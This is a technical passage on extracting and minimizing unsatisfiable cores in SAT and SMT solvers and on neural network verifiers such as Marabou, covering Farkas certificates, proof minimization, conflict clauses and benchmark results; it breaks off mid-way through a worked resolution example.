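A SAT solver takes a formula made of clauses, each an "or" of true/false variables and their negations. During the search it derives new clauses from old ones. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver eventually derives the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The original clauses used in this derivation form a core, so a tool can find one by tracing the derivation backward. It can then run the solver on the core alone and trace again, repeating this until the core stops shrinking.

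Dershowitz and colleagues start from one such trace and delete clauses one at a time. To test a clause, their algorithm removes it and everything derived from it, but passes all other derived clauses back to the solver so that it doesn't have to derive them again. If the clause is unnecessary, the algorithm replaces the old derivation with the new one and also deletes any original clause that the new one doesn't use.

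They compared the methods on 16 formulas from hardware verification. Three of them show how much the cost varies:

| Formula | Clauses | One trace | Repeated traces | Minimal, reusing derived clauses | Minimal, repeated traces then plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4pipe | 80,213 | 23,305 (9 s) | 17,724 (171 s) | 17,184 (3,527 s) | 17,182 (24,111 s) |
| barrel8 | 20,083 | 14,416 (384 s) | 11,249 (9,660 s) | 10,076 (2,509 s) | none in 24 hours |
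| longmult7 | 10,335 | 3,723 (17 s) | 3,429 (91 s) | 2,979 (6,217 s) | 2,979 (6,154 s) |

On 4pipe, nine seconds of tracing removes 71% of the clauses, and three minutes gives a core within 540 clauses of the minimal one. Computing the minimal core takes about an hour. On barrel8, however, the minimal core takes less time to compute than the fully traced one. Across all 16 formulas, the cores from a single trace have 53% more clauses in total than the minimal cores, and those from repeated traces have 11% more. On these formulas, then, most of the reduction comes from extracting any core, even one that isn't minimal.

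Tracing requires a record of the derivation, which can be very large. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler (2013), in *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs*, found that keeping this record multiplied one solver's memory use by 100 on several benchmarks. Their tool needs only a list of the derived clauses in the order they were derived. It checks the list backward, marks the clauses each step used, and skips unmarked derived clauses. The marked original clauses form the core.

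### Cores from SMT solvers

SMT solvers, which add arithmetic to the true/false reasoning, extract cores in similar ways, two of which Cimatti and colleagues describe. MathSAT and CVC3 trace a proof, while Yices and Z3 attach a switch variable to each clause, and the core consists of the clauses whose switches appear in the final conflict. None of the four solvers had a step for making the core smaller.

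Cimatti and colleagues propose recording each arithmetic fact that the solver proves, adding these facts to the formula as clauses, and passing the result to a SAT core extractor. The extractor does no arithmetic, so it can keep unnecessary clauses. For example, "$x \ne 0$ or $x \ne 1$" is always true and never belongs in a minimal core, but the extractor treats $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ as unrelated variables.

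Cimatti and colleagues tested the new method on 561 benchmarks and compared it with CAMUS, a tool that returns minimal cores. CAMUS finished only 144 of them, even with triple the time limit. On the benchmarks that both tools solved, CAMUS's minimal cores were on average 32% larger than the cores from the new method, which don't have to be minimal (the median was 2% larger). They checked the most extreme cases by hand and confirmed that the large cores were minimal.

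Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski (2016), in *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, ran the deletion filter on top of Z3. Over 498 benchmarks, it reduced the average core from 820 clauses to 454. Z3 took about 2.5 seconds to find the initial core, while finding a minimal one took about 30 seconds. On 108 benchmarks, the filter did not finish within ten minutes.

They also minimized whole assertions instead of clauses, which is closer to a verifier's path, with its tens of decisions rather than thousands. The average core shrank from 42 assertions to 27 in about seven seconds, and 41 of 395 benchmarks timed out. In both experiments more than half of the initial core remained, far above one eighth. Once a solver has supplied a core like these, deleting one constraint at a time should therefore need fewer tests than QuickXplain's bound, though halving makes more sense on a raw path.

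The size of the minimized core also depends on the starting core. On the 375 benchmarks that every configuration solved, minimizing Z3's cores left an average of 470 clauses, while minimizing MathSAT's smaller cores left 429. Starting from MathSAT's cores took 28 seconds on average, compared with 23 seconds for Z3's.

Guthmann and colleagues adapted a shortcut from SAT tools called rotation. When dropping a clause makes the rest satisfiable, the solver returns a solution that violates only that clause. Rotation changes this solution slightly so that the dropped clause holds. If exactly one other clause now fails, that clause is also necessary, and the filter can skip testing it.

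On the three-neuron path, suppose the filter has deleted decision 3, dropped decision 1, and found the input $(1, 0)$. The input $(0, 1)$ satisfies decision 1, violates only decision 2, and gives $y = 2$. Running the network once on this input replaces a solver call. In the SMT experiments, rotation cut the average number of tests from 559 to 372, but the average time fell only from 30.5 to 29.7 seconds, since each changed solution needs its own arithmetic check.

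Z3 still does not guarantee minimal cores. *ProofPulse* (2026) presents a tool that shows which parts of a program a correctness proof relies on. The paper reports that unnecessary members in Z3's cores led to false dependencies. The tool can remove these members with a deletion filter, which added little time because the cores were small.

### What minimality costs

In theory, the time needed to find a minimal core depends mostly on the test. For true/false clauses, each test is a SAT call, which can take exponential time, but the deletion filter makes at most $n$ calls after the first. A polynomial number of SAT calls is not enough to find a smallest core unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are equal.

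A verifier that tests paths with a linear relaxation can compute a minimal core in polynomial time, because each test is a linear program. If it kept the exact network in the background instead, each test would be an NP-complete query.

The deletion filter can be too slow even when it runs in polynomial time. If a single linear program closes a leaf with 40 decisions on its path, the filter adds up to 40 more programs at that leaf, and a search tree can have hundreds of thousands of leaves. Computing minimal cores reduces the total work only if they save more elsewhere in the search than the filter adds.

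Belov and colleagues measured this trade-off in hardware verification. Their tool builds a simplified version of a chip design from the gates that appear in unsat cores, then tries to prove the property on that version. They chose designs that a strong prover could not settle in 900 seconds. For most of them, minimizing the cores no more than doubled the time needed to build the simplified design. Minimization increased the total time on the easier designs but greatly reduced it on several hard ones. On one, the final proof took just under 500 seconds instead of more than 1,400, and the total time fell by a factor of three. On another, the total time fell by a factor of 13. To their surprise, minimization sometimes made the simplified design larger.

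### When the test gives up

A core is guaranteed to be minimal only if the test used to shrink it is always correct. Rodler states that QuickXplain requires a sound and complete oracle, and the deletion filter requires one too. In practice, tests can time out, and a relaxed test can return a spurious solution when the problem is infeasible.

Deleting a constraint is safe only after proving that the remaining constraints are infeasible. Every set along the way, including the final one, is then a core, no matter how many tests fail to give such a proof. Chinneck's version for mixed-integer programs keeps a constraint when its test hits the limit and labels it "dubious". If any dubious constraints remain at the end, the infeasible set may not be minimal. The algorithms in *Boosting Minimal Unsatisfiable Core Extraction* (Nadel, 2010), if time runs out, also return a small core that may not be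 minimal.

A solver can also set the limit low on purpose. *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (2026) describes a solver that gives up on a test after 5,000 conflicts. It minimizes cores in a separate thread so that the main search never waits.

The opposite mistake, reporting "infeasible" when a solution exists, is much worse. Solvers for general nonlinear constraints often report "infeasible" when they have only failed to find a solution. The deletion filter then returns what Chinneck calls a minimal intractable subsystem, a minimal set of constraints that this solver cannot solve with these settings. The set may well have a solution. If a verifier treated a failed search for counterexamples as proof of infeasibility, it could learn a false conflict clause and then skip a real counterexample.

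Time limits also undermine the argument that one pass is enough. That argument holds only if the test is monotone, meaning that if it refutes a set of constraints, it also refutes every set containing them. The triangle relaxation is monotone because extra decisions can only narrow the bounds, and the triangle for a narrower range lies inside the old one. A solver with a time limit may refute a small set and then run out of time on a larger one. A constraint that the filter kept early on might then become removable after later deletions, and finding it would take another pass.

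To test whether a core needs a decision, the parallel solver reverses the decision instead of dropping it. The core already shows that the original decision is incompatible with the others, so if the reversed decision is too, the others are contradictory by themselves and the decision is unnecessary. This suits ReLU networks particularly well because the reversed decision still fixes the neuron's phase, so the verifier doesn't have to use the triangle relaxation for that neuron.

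With $y \ge 0.8$ on the three-neuron path, the triangle relaxation with its initial bounds needed decision 3 to prove infeasibility. Reversing that decision makes neuron 3 active, so $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, while the other two decisions require $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_2 \le 0$. Both inputs must then be 0, which gives $y = 0$. The linear program is therefore infeasible, so the filter can delete decision 3.

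## Reading a core off a proof of infeasibility

The deletion filter solves a new linear program for every decision it tests, but the linear program that closed the leaf already contains a core. When a solver finds a linear program infeasible, it can also return a Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers that combines the constraints into an evident contradiction. Any constraint whose multiplier is zero is unnecessary.

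### The Farkas lemma in Marabou's form

Marabou writes the linear part of a query as a set of equations, plus a lower and an upper bound on each variable:

$$
Av = 0, \qquad l \le v \le u .
$$

The vector $v$ contains the network's inputs and outputs, along with each neuron's value $z$ before the ReLU and $h$ after it. Each ReLU also has an auxiliary variable $a = h - z$, which is never negative. With this variable, a phase decision only has to change bounds. Making a neuron inactive sets the upper bounds of $z$ and $h$ to 0. Making it active sets the lower bound of $z$ and the upper bound of $a$ to 0, which forces $h = z$.

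Now choose a multiplier $w_j$ for each equation and add up the multiplied equations. The result has the form $\sum_i c_i v_i = 0$, and the largest value that the left side can reach within the bounds is

$$
\Delta = \sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i .
$$

If $\Delta$ is negative, the left side cannot equal zero, so the constraints have no solution. Conversely, by the Farkas lemma, whenever the constraints have no solution, some choice of multipliers makes $\Delta$ negative. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) proves this by constructing the multipliers from a run of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs.

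Computing $\Delta$ uses one bound for each variable with a non-zero coefficient, the upper bound if $c_i$ is positive and the lower bound if it is negative. These bounds alone contradict the equations, so they form a core. Finding them takes one vector-matrix multiplication and no further solver call. To get a core of phase decisions, the verifier keeps the decisions that set any of these bounds.

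On the three-neuron path, where all neurons are inactive and the bad output is $y \ge 1.5$, the equation $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - y = 0$ with multiplier 1 gives $\Delta = 0 + 0 + 0 - 1.5 = -1.5$. All three decisions contribute a bound, so the core is the whole path. But a different certificate shows that the decision on neuron 3 is enough by itself. The triangle relaxation gives $h_1 \le (x_1+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (x_2+1)/2$. Adding these to $h_3 \le 0$ and to half of $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ gives $y \le 1$, which contradicts $y \ge 1.5$. Reading off a core requires no further solving, but the core's size depends on which certificate the solver returns.

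### Vertices and minimal cores

A theorem that Gleeson and Ryan published in 1990, in *Identifying Minimally Infeasible Subsystems of Inequalities*, describes which certificates give minimal cores. Take a system of inequalities $Ax \le b$ with no solution. A certificate is a list of multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$ with $\lambda A = 0$ and $\lambda b < 0$, and scaling it makes $\lambda b = -1$. All the scaled certificates together form a polyhedron:

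$$
P = \{\lambda : \lambda A = 0,\ \lambda b = -1,\ \lambda \ge 0\}.
$$

The minimal cores correspond one-to-one to the vertices of $P$, a theorem that Amaldi and colleagues state in this form. The inequalities in a core are those with non-zero multipliers at the corresponding vertex.

Suppose a certificate $\lambda$ uses a set of inequalities that is not minimal. Then there is a certificate $\mu$ that uses only some of them. A small step from $\lambda$ toward $\mu$ stays in $P$, and so does a small step the opposite way, because $\mu$ is zero wherever $\lambda$ is. So $\lambda$ lies inside a line segment in $P$ and is not a vertex. Conversely, if $\lambda$ is not a vertex, it lies inside such a segment. Moving along that line in one direction or the other brings some multiplier to zero. This gives a certificate that uses fewer inequalities, so the original set was not minimal.

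The simplex method often produces a minimal core with no extra work. It keeps rewriting the equations so that certain variables, the basic ones, each appear in only one equation. It reports "infeasible" when one of these equations cannot hold within the bounds on its variables. Adding any other equation would introduce that equation's own basic variable, so any certificate that uses only the failing equation's variables must be a multiple of the failing equation. Therefore, no proper subset of the failing equation's bounds is contradictory. However, Marabou also tightens bounds while it solves, and a certificate that combines several tightening steps may no longer guarantee a minimal core.

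Even without the tightening, the core may not be a minimal set of phase decisions, because the theorem treats every inequality as removable, including those that a verifier always keeps. On the three-neuron path, the certificate with $\Delta = -1.5$ uses four bounds, $h_1 \le 0$, $h_2 \le 0$, $h_3 \le 0$ and $y \ge 1.5$. This set of bounds is minimal, since dropping any one of them leaves a set with a solution. The corresponding set of phase decisions is not minimal, because the triangle relaxation stays in force and makes two of the decisions redundant.

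Grouping causes the same trouble. A phase decision sets two bounds at once, so a verifier removes either both or neither. Kellner, Pfetsch and Theobald (2018), in *Irreducible infeasible subsystems of semidefinite systems*, give an example with three groups of inequalities in two variables $s$ and $t$:

- group 1 contains $s \le 0$
- group 2 contains $s + t \ge 1$
- group 3 contains both $t - s \le -1$ and $s \ge 2$

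One vertex of $P$ combines $s \le 0$, $s + t \ge 1$ and $t - s \le -1$, so it involves all three groups. But groups 1 and 3 already contradict each other, since $s$ cannot be both at most 0 and at least 2. Only half of the theorem therefore holds for groups. Every minimal core of groups still corresponds to at least one vertex, but a vertex does not always give a minimal core, so a verifier that reads phase decisions off a vertex may get a core with unnecessary decisions.

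### Why a core can have more decisions than the network has inputs

Amaldi and colleagues also quote an older result by Motzkin and Fan that the coefficient matrix of a minimal infeasible system of $m$ linear inequalities has rank $m - 1$. The rank cannot exceed the number of variables $d$, so $m$ is at most $d + 1$. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so this bound might suggest that six phase decisions are always enough to close a leaf.

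Once every phase is fixed, each neuron is a linear function of the five inputs, and at most six of the resulting inequalities are needed for a contradiction. The phase decisions behind those inequalities do not necessarily form a core, though. The inequalities have only five variables because each phase decision in the network also supplied an equation, $h = z$ or $h = 0$, that eliminated a neuron's output. Dropping a decision also removes its equation, so the neuron's output becomes a variable again.

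A network with one input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ shows the effect. Four neurons each receive $x$, the output $y$ is the sum of their outputs, and the bad output is $y \ge 0.4$. On the path where all four neurons are inactive, every decision restricts the input to $x \le 0$. With only three of the decisions, the triangle relaxation still lets the fourth neuron output 0.5 at $x = 0$, so the constraints have a solution. The minimal core therefore has four decisions, although $d + 1$ is 2 if we count only the input. The linear program has five variables (the input and the four neuron outputs), so the limit is six inequalities. Recomputing the bounds would shrink this core to one decision, because the four neurons always have the same phase.

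### How Marabou builds a proof

Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to record the information needed for certificates. For each equation that the simplex method derives, Marabou can recover the multipliers that produce it from the original equations. It also stores two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for deriving its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When Marabou tightens a bound, it updates the list so that it refers only to bounds from the query and from phase decisions. The memory these lists use therefore doesn't grow with the number of tightening steps. If a variable's lower bound ends up above its upper bound, subtracting one list from the other gives a certificate.

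In one of their examples, $x_1$ is at least 2, $x_2$ is at most 1, and a neuron receives $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$. Then $z_1$ is at least 1, which contradicts the decision to make the neuron inactive, since that requires $z_1 \le 0$. The certificate multiplies the neuron's equation by $-1$, which gives $-x_1 + x_2 + z_1 = 0$. But the bounds make the left side at most $-2 + 1 + 0 = -1$. The core contains the decision to make the neuron inactive and the two input bounds.

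Some deductions, such as inferring $h = 0$ from $z \le 0$, rely on the ReLU itself and have no linear certificate. Marabou records such a deduction as a lemma, along with the rule it applied and a certificate for the bound it started from. A complete proof of UNSAT is a copy of the search tree in which inner nodes record the splits and leaves hold certificates. A lemma is valid at the node where Marabou derived it and at all its descendants.

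A proof checker traverses this tree. It confirms that the two children of each split cover both phases of a ReLU, applies the rule used to derive each lemma, and computes $\Delta$ at each leaf. It does not need to choose splits or solve linear programs.

On 180 ACAS Xu queries, recording the proofs increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7%. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them, and the checker went through more than 1.46 million leaves. It rejected 77 leaves, from 16 queries. The SMT solver cvc5, which handles those leaves more precisely, showed in less than 20 seconds per query that all 77 were infeasible. The UNSAT answers were therefore correct, although rounding errors had made some of the certificates invalid.

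### Tracing which lemmas a proof needs

Marabou's proofs are very large because it records lemmas as soon as it derives them, before it is clear whether the proof will need them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues remove the unnecessary lemmas in two stages.

The first is dependency analysis, which starts whenever a leaf closes:

1. Combine the equations with the leaf's multipliers to get the coefficients $c_i$.
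2. For each non-zero coefficient, look up where the corresponding bound came from. It is part of the query, or a phase decision set it, or a lemma did.
3. If it came from a lemma, mark that lemma as used and repeat the procedure on the lemma's own certificate.

Marabou numbers lemmas in the order it derives them, and step 3 is limited to earlier lemmas, so the procedure cannot loop. It ends when everything traces back to the query and the decisions. Marabou can delete unmarked lemmas as soon as it has finished the part of the tree where they are valid. The decisions that the trace reaches are a core of the path. PICID later turned such cores into conflict clauses.

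The second stage is the smallest-first removal described earlier, with $|\Delta|$ as the margin. Suppose a lemma lowered the upper bound of a variable with positive coefficient $c$ from $u$ to $u'$. The lemma's contribution to $\Delta$ is $c(u' - u)$, which is negative or zero, and removing the lemma raises $\Delta$ by the size of this contribution. The algorithm treats a lemma's own certificate in the same way, but measures the margin against the bound that the lemma requires.

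### A worked example

Isac and colleagues illustrate both stages with a toy network. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[1, 2]$, and its three ReLU neurons and output are

$$
z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = -2h_1, \qquad z_3 = h_1, \qquad y = h_2 + 2h_3 .
$$

No input can produce the bad output $y \le -1$, since $h_2$ and $h_3$ are never negative. Marabou derives two lemmas before reaching a contradiction. One is $h_2 \le 0$, which holds because $z_2 = -2h_1$ cannot be positive. The other lowers the upper bound of $z_3$ from 1 to 0.

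The certificate multiplies $h_1 - z_3 = 0$ by $-1$ and $h_2 + 2h_3 - y = 0$ by $-2$. The sum is

$$
-h_1 + z_3 - 2h_2 - 4h_3 + 2y = 0 .
$$

Within the bounds, the left side is at most $0 + 0 - 0 - 0 - 2 = -2$, so $\Delta = -2$. Since $h_2$ has a negative coefficient, the certificate uses its lower bound. It doesn't use the lemma about the upper bound of $h_2$, so dependency analysis removes that lemma.

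The lemma about $z_3$ does affect the sum, because $z_3$ has a positive coefficient. It contributes $1 \cdot (0 - 1) = -1$. Restoring the old bound gives $0 + 1 - 0 - 0 - 2 = -1$, which is still negative, so the proof holds without either lemma.

At a leaf, the remaining sum must stay strictly below zero, so a lemma should be removed only if the total contribution is less than $|\Delta|$. The published algorithm also removes it when the two are equal. Suppose the bad output were $y \le -0.5$ instead. Then $\Delta$ would be $-1$, and the lemma about $z_3$ would still contribute exactly $-1$. The algorithm would remove it and leave a sum of at most 0, which is not a contradiction. Equality is harmless in a lemma's own certificate, which then proves exactly the required bound. Exact ties are probably rare with floating-point numbers, and a checker that requires a negative sum would reject the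 leaf, so the error can invalidate a proof without causing a false one to be accepted.

### What is minimal here

Removing the lemmas that contribute least to the certificate first leaves the fewest lemmas only for a fixed set of multipliers. In the toy network, other multipliers give a smaller certificate. The certificate above still uses five bounds after both lemmas are removed: the lower bounds of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ and the upper bounds of $z_3$ and $y$. Using only the output equation, multiplied by $-1$, gives $-h_2 - 2h_3 + y = 0$, whose left side is at most $-1$. This certificate needs three bounds and no lemmas.

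The same arithmetic, applied to phase decisions, can produce a core that is not minimal. On the three-neuron path, the original certificate has $\Delta = -1.5$. Dropping the decision on neuron 1 lets $h_1$ rise to 1 and raises $\Delta$ to $-0.5$. Dropping neuron 2's decision as well would raise $\Delta$ to 0.5, and dropping neuron 3's instead would raise it to 1.5. Two decisions remain, the fewest this certificate allows, although {3 inactive} is a core. The deletion filter finds this smaller core if it tests the decisions in order, because each solver call can find a new certificate. Isac and colleagues suggest altering the multipliers as future work.

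The order of removal also matters across certificates. Suppose a certificate has a margin of 1 and depends on two lemmas, with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6. The algorithm can remove only one of them, because together they exceed the margin. If it starts with the smallest contribution, it removes the 0.5 lemma from this certificate, but if another part of the proof uses that lemma, both lemmas stay in the proof. Isac and colleagues therefore skip removing lemmas already used elsewhere, which lets the algorithm remove the 0.6 lemma and shorten the proof.

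Finding a smallest core, rather than just a minimal one, takes a lot of computation and may gain little. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti, 2026) cites an experiment by Lera-Leri and colleagues on auction and scheduling problems. The smallest core had more than two constraints fewer than the one from the commercial solver CPLEX in only 7% of cases, and it took about 10,000 times as long to compute. Cores in neural networks may behave differently. Fischetti's own method, which lets the solver remove variable bounds and integer requirements as well as constraints, proved a core smallest on only about half of 30 test problems.

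### How much smaller the proofs get

Isac and colleagues tested their algorithms on six sets of queries: ACAS Xu, safety certificates for control systems (CERSYVE), an MNIST classifier (CORA), a wine classifier (MaxLeaky), robot navigation, and text classifiers (SafeNLP). They measured a proof's size by its number of certificates, counting both leaves and lemmas. The averages below include only queries that every version solved.

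| Benchmark | Original proof | After dependency analysis | After cheapest-first removal as well | Checking time, original and final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 66.4 s, 7.8 s |
| CERSYVE | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 | 13.8 s, 2.6 s |
| CORA | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | 1,633 s, 266 s |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 | 2.7 s, 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | 0.32 s, 0.11 s |
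| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | 5.9 s, 1.0 s |

The proofs shrink by 37% to 82%, mostly because of dependency analysis. On ACAS Xu, dependency analysis removes 80% of the certificates, and cheapest-first removal then removes 11% of the rest. Cheapest-first removal has a larger effect on CORA and SafeNLP, where it removes about two-fifths of the certificates that remain after dependency analysis. Trying first to drop lemmas that depend on many others gives nearly the same proof sizes on every benchmark except CORA, where it leaves 11,550 certificates. This order slows verification by 7% to 20% on five of the benchmarks and speeds it up slightly on MaxLeaky. With cheapest-first removal, verification ranges from 2% faster to 24% slower.

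On CORA, checking the original proofs takes longer than producing them, and verification and checking together average 2,911 seconds per query. Dependency analysis alone reduces this average to 1,719 seconds. Adding cheapest-first removal raises it to 1,849 seconds, because the removal adds more time to verification than it saves in checking.

The number of queries solved also depends mainly on dependency analysis. For ACAS Xu, with 16 GB of memory and five hours per query, the results on 180 queries were:

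| Version | SAT | UNSAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| Dependency analysis | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| With cheapest-first removal | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| With most-dependent-first removal | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

The original version never ran out of time, but it ran out of memory on almost a third of the queries. Dependency analysis eliminated those failures and proved 25 more properties. Both kinds of further minimization lost some of these proofs, and the memory failures returned. Isac and colleagues do not explain why, and the average proof sizes don't reveal the reason because they exclude queries on which any version failed.

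Elsewhere, cheapest-first removal slightly raised the number of UNSAT answers, from 118 to 122 on CORA and from 214 to 219 on SafeNLP. The original version gave 107 and 196. Tracing the core of a proof therefore gives a clear gain on these benchmarks, while minimizing the lists of lemmas changes the count by a few queries in either direction.

### Checking proofs independently

Marabou's own proof checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could accept an incorrect proof. Fischetti found an example of this risk in mathematical optimization, where a competition's official checker had accepted a set of constraints as infeasible, but exact arithmetic showed that the set has a solution.

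Farkas certificates are fairly easy to check exactly. A checker can treat the multipliers as exact fractions and recompute $\Delta$ without rounding. If the result is negative, the contradiction is real, however the solver found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) builds on this idea so that nobody has to trust the solver. The time for one check grows linearly with the number of non-zero entries in the constraint matrix and the length of the fractions, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025).

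The margin $|\Delta|$ also absorbs small rounding errors in the multipliers. Removing lemmas uses up part of this margin, so a heavily minimized certificate is more likely to fail an exact check. Leaving a small part of the margin unused would avoid this.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker that uses exact arithmetic and proved that it never accepts a proof for a query that has a solution. It accepted all 456 proofs they ran it on, which came from a vehicle-collision benchmark and a robot-navigation benchmark. They left out another 50 proofs because these were larger than 5 MB. The checker took about 25 seconds to check a proof, while Marabou took between five and six seconds on average to solve a query and at most 0.03 seconds to check its own proof.

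Smaller proofs should help most with a checker this slow, but nobody has measured the gain. The guarantee does not yet cover lemmas based on the ReLU, so Desmartin and colleagues switched those deductions off in Marabou. The minimization algorithms remove these lemmas, and the guarantee would already cover a proof that turns out to need none of them, like the one for the toy network.

PICID instead writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so they can be checked by Carcara, an existing checker that uses exact arithmetic. Carcara has not been formally verified, but its code is much smaller than PICID's. Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID gave a wrong UNSAT answer on one query, and the failed check showed which steps might have caused the error. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, so checking them would not reveal an error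 there.

Removing lemmas can shrink a proof only so far, because the proof still needs a certificate for every leaf of the search tree, and the tree can grow exponentially. No method can guarantee short proofs for all UNSAT queries unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose shrinking the tree. They would merge similar neurons to get a smaller network that allows every behavior of the original, prove the property there, and add a separate proof that the merging was sound. They expect much smaller proofs but have not yet measured them.

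## How a core prunes the search and what verifiers gain from it

A core can shorten the search while it is still running, because the verifier can discard, without testing, any other subproblem that contains the core's decisions. A core can also be used to shrink a finished proof, which makes the proof easier to store and check but comes too late to shorten the search.

### From a core to a conflict clause

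Write $r_i$ for "neuron $i$ is active" and $\neg r_i$ for "neuron $i$ is inactive". The conflict clause for a core $\{\ell_1, \dots, \ell_k\}$ is its negation,

$$
\neg \ell_1 \lor \neg \ell_2 \lor \dots \lor \neg \ell_k ,
$$

which requires at least one of the decisions to be false. On the three-neuron path, with $y \ge 1.5$ as the bad output, the core {1 inactive, 2 inactive} gives the clause $r_1 \lor r_2$, and {3 inactive} gives the clause $r_3$. The whole path gives $r_1 \lor r_2 \lor r_3$. The counterexample $(1, 1)$ makes all three neurons active, so it satisfies every one of these clauses. This is true of any counterexample and any genuine core, because the clause follows from the query. Learning it never removes a counterexample.

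A core of $k$ decisions fixes $k$ phases, so with $n$ unstable neurons its clause rules out $2^{n-k}$ of the $2^n$ phase patterns. Each decision dropped from the core doubles that number. Some of these patterns cannot occur, though. In the three-neuron network, neuron 3 receives the sum of what neurons 1 and 2 receive, so it cannot be inactive while both of them are active, or active while both are inactive. The only exception is the input $(0, 0)$, where each neuron can count as either active or inactive.

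| Core | Patterns ruled out, of 8 | Patterns ruled out that inputs can produce, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3 inactive} | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2 inactive} | 2 | 1 |
| {3 inactive} | 4 | 3 |

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use the number of activation patterns a learned clause blocks to explain why their verifier NeuralSAT does well on large networks. Their largest network has 62,464 neurons, and the clauses learned on it contain 16 decisions on average, so a clause of that length can block $2^{62448}$ patterns. This number is so large only because the network has so many neurons, and it amounts to one in 65,536 of all patterns.

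Most patterns in a real network are also impossible. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network form six layers of 50. Those of the first layer cut the five-dimensional input space along 50 hyperplanes, which makes at most

$$
\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{50}{i} = 2{,}369{,}936
$$

pieces. On each piece the next layer's neurons again receive linear functions of the five inputs, so they cut it into at most that many smaller pieces. After six layers there are at most about $2 \times 10^{38}$ pieces, out of $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. A clause could rule out an astronomical number of patterns without excluding a single input.

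Impossible patterns can still take time to refute, since a verifier that uses a relaxation may have to split several times first. A better measure of a clause is therefore how many subproblems it saves the verifier from testing.

### Why the whole path is not enough

By that measure, a clause made of the whole path has no value in a single tree search. The path to any other leaf separates from the closed path at some split, where one path makes a neuron active and the other makes it inactive. The other leaf therefore contradicts at least one decision on the closed path. That contradiction satisfies the clause, so no branch that the search has yet to visit can violate it.

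Combining clauses that each rule out the full path to a node doesn't help. If both children of a node close, their clauses together imply the clause for the node's path, but the search tree already records that the node is finished.

A core reduces the search by leaving out unnecessary decisions. Suppose the verifier first makes neuron 1 inactive and then neuron 3. The triangle relaxation allows $y = 2.5$ after the first decision but only $y \le 1$ after the second, so the verifier closes the leaf. The whole path gives the clause $r_1 \lor r_3$. If the verifier later splits on neuron 3 in the branch where neuron 1 is active, it has to test {1 active, 3 inactive}, and the relaxation again gives $y \le 1$. A verifier that had found the core {3 inactive} would have skipped this test.

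If the verifier splits the same neurons in the same order on every branch, a core of $k$ decisions from a path of $m$ can recur at up to $2^{m-k}$ nodes of the same depth. For a path of 40 decisions and a core of three, that is about 137 billion nodes. Real savings are much smaller, because most branches close earlier and because verifiers choose the next neuron separately in each subproblem, so many branches never split on the core's neurons.

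If the verifier ran the same monotone test on the parent node, the last decision on the path belongs to every core that the test can find. The test failed to refute the parent, which has all the decisions except the last, so it can't refute any subset of those decisions either. The deletion filter therefore doesn't need to try removing the last decision.

Whole-path clauses become useful once the search is no longer a single tree. After a restart, the verifier may split the neurons in a different order and reach the same combination again. This can also happen when several solvers work in parallel or when the verifier keeps clauses between runs.

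### Unit propagation

A clause can prune the search before it reaches the forbidden combination. Once the current path contains all but one of the decisions in a core, the remaining neuron must take the phase opposite to the one in the core. This step is called unit propagation in SAT solving. It fixes the neuron's phase without a split, so the verifier can replace the neuron's triangle with the exact line for that phase, which can tighten the bounds on later neurons. The forced phase may also leave another core with only one decision missing from the path, which forces another phase.

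Once the search has made $k - 1$ of the $k$ decisions in a core, the remaining neuron must take the phase opposite to the one in the core, so shorter cores tend to prune nearer the root. A core with a single decision fixes that neuron's phase at the root for the rest of the search.

### Jumping back several levels

When a leaf closes, ordinary backtracking reverses the most recent decision. A solver with conflict clauses can go back further. Duong and colleagues explain how with five neurons and four clauses:

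$$
\neg r_1 \lor r_2, \qquad \neg r_1 \lor r_3 \lor r_5, \qquad \neg r_2 \lor r_4, \qquad \neg r_3 \lor \neg r_4 .
$$

Each decision starts a new level, and any phases it forces belong to the same level. At level 3 the solver made neuron 5 inactive, and at level 6 it makes neuron 1 active. Unit propagation then makes neurons 2, 4 and 3 active, which violates the last clause.

The solver now traces the conflict back to its causes by resolution, a rule that merges two clauses containing opposite phases of one neuron and drops that neuron:

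1. Start with the violated clause, $\neg r_3 \lor \neg r_4$.
2. Neuron 3 became active because of $\neg r_1 \lor r_3 \lor r_5$. Merging the two clauses gives $\neg r_4 \lor \neg r_1 \lor r_5$.
3. Neuron 4 became active because of $\neg r_2 \lor r_4$. Merging gives $\neg r_2 \lor \neg r_1 \lor r_5$.
4. Neuron 2 became active because of $\neg r_1 \lor r_2$. Merging gives $\neg r_1 \lor r_5$.

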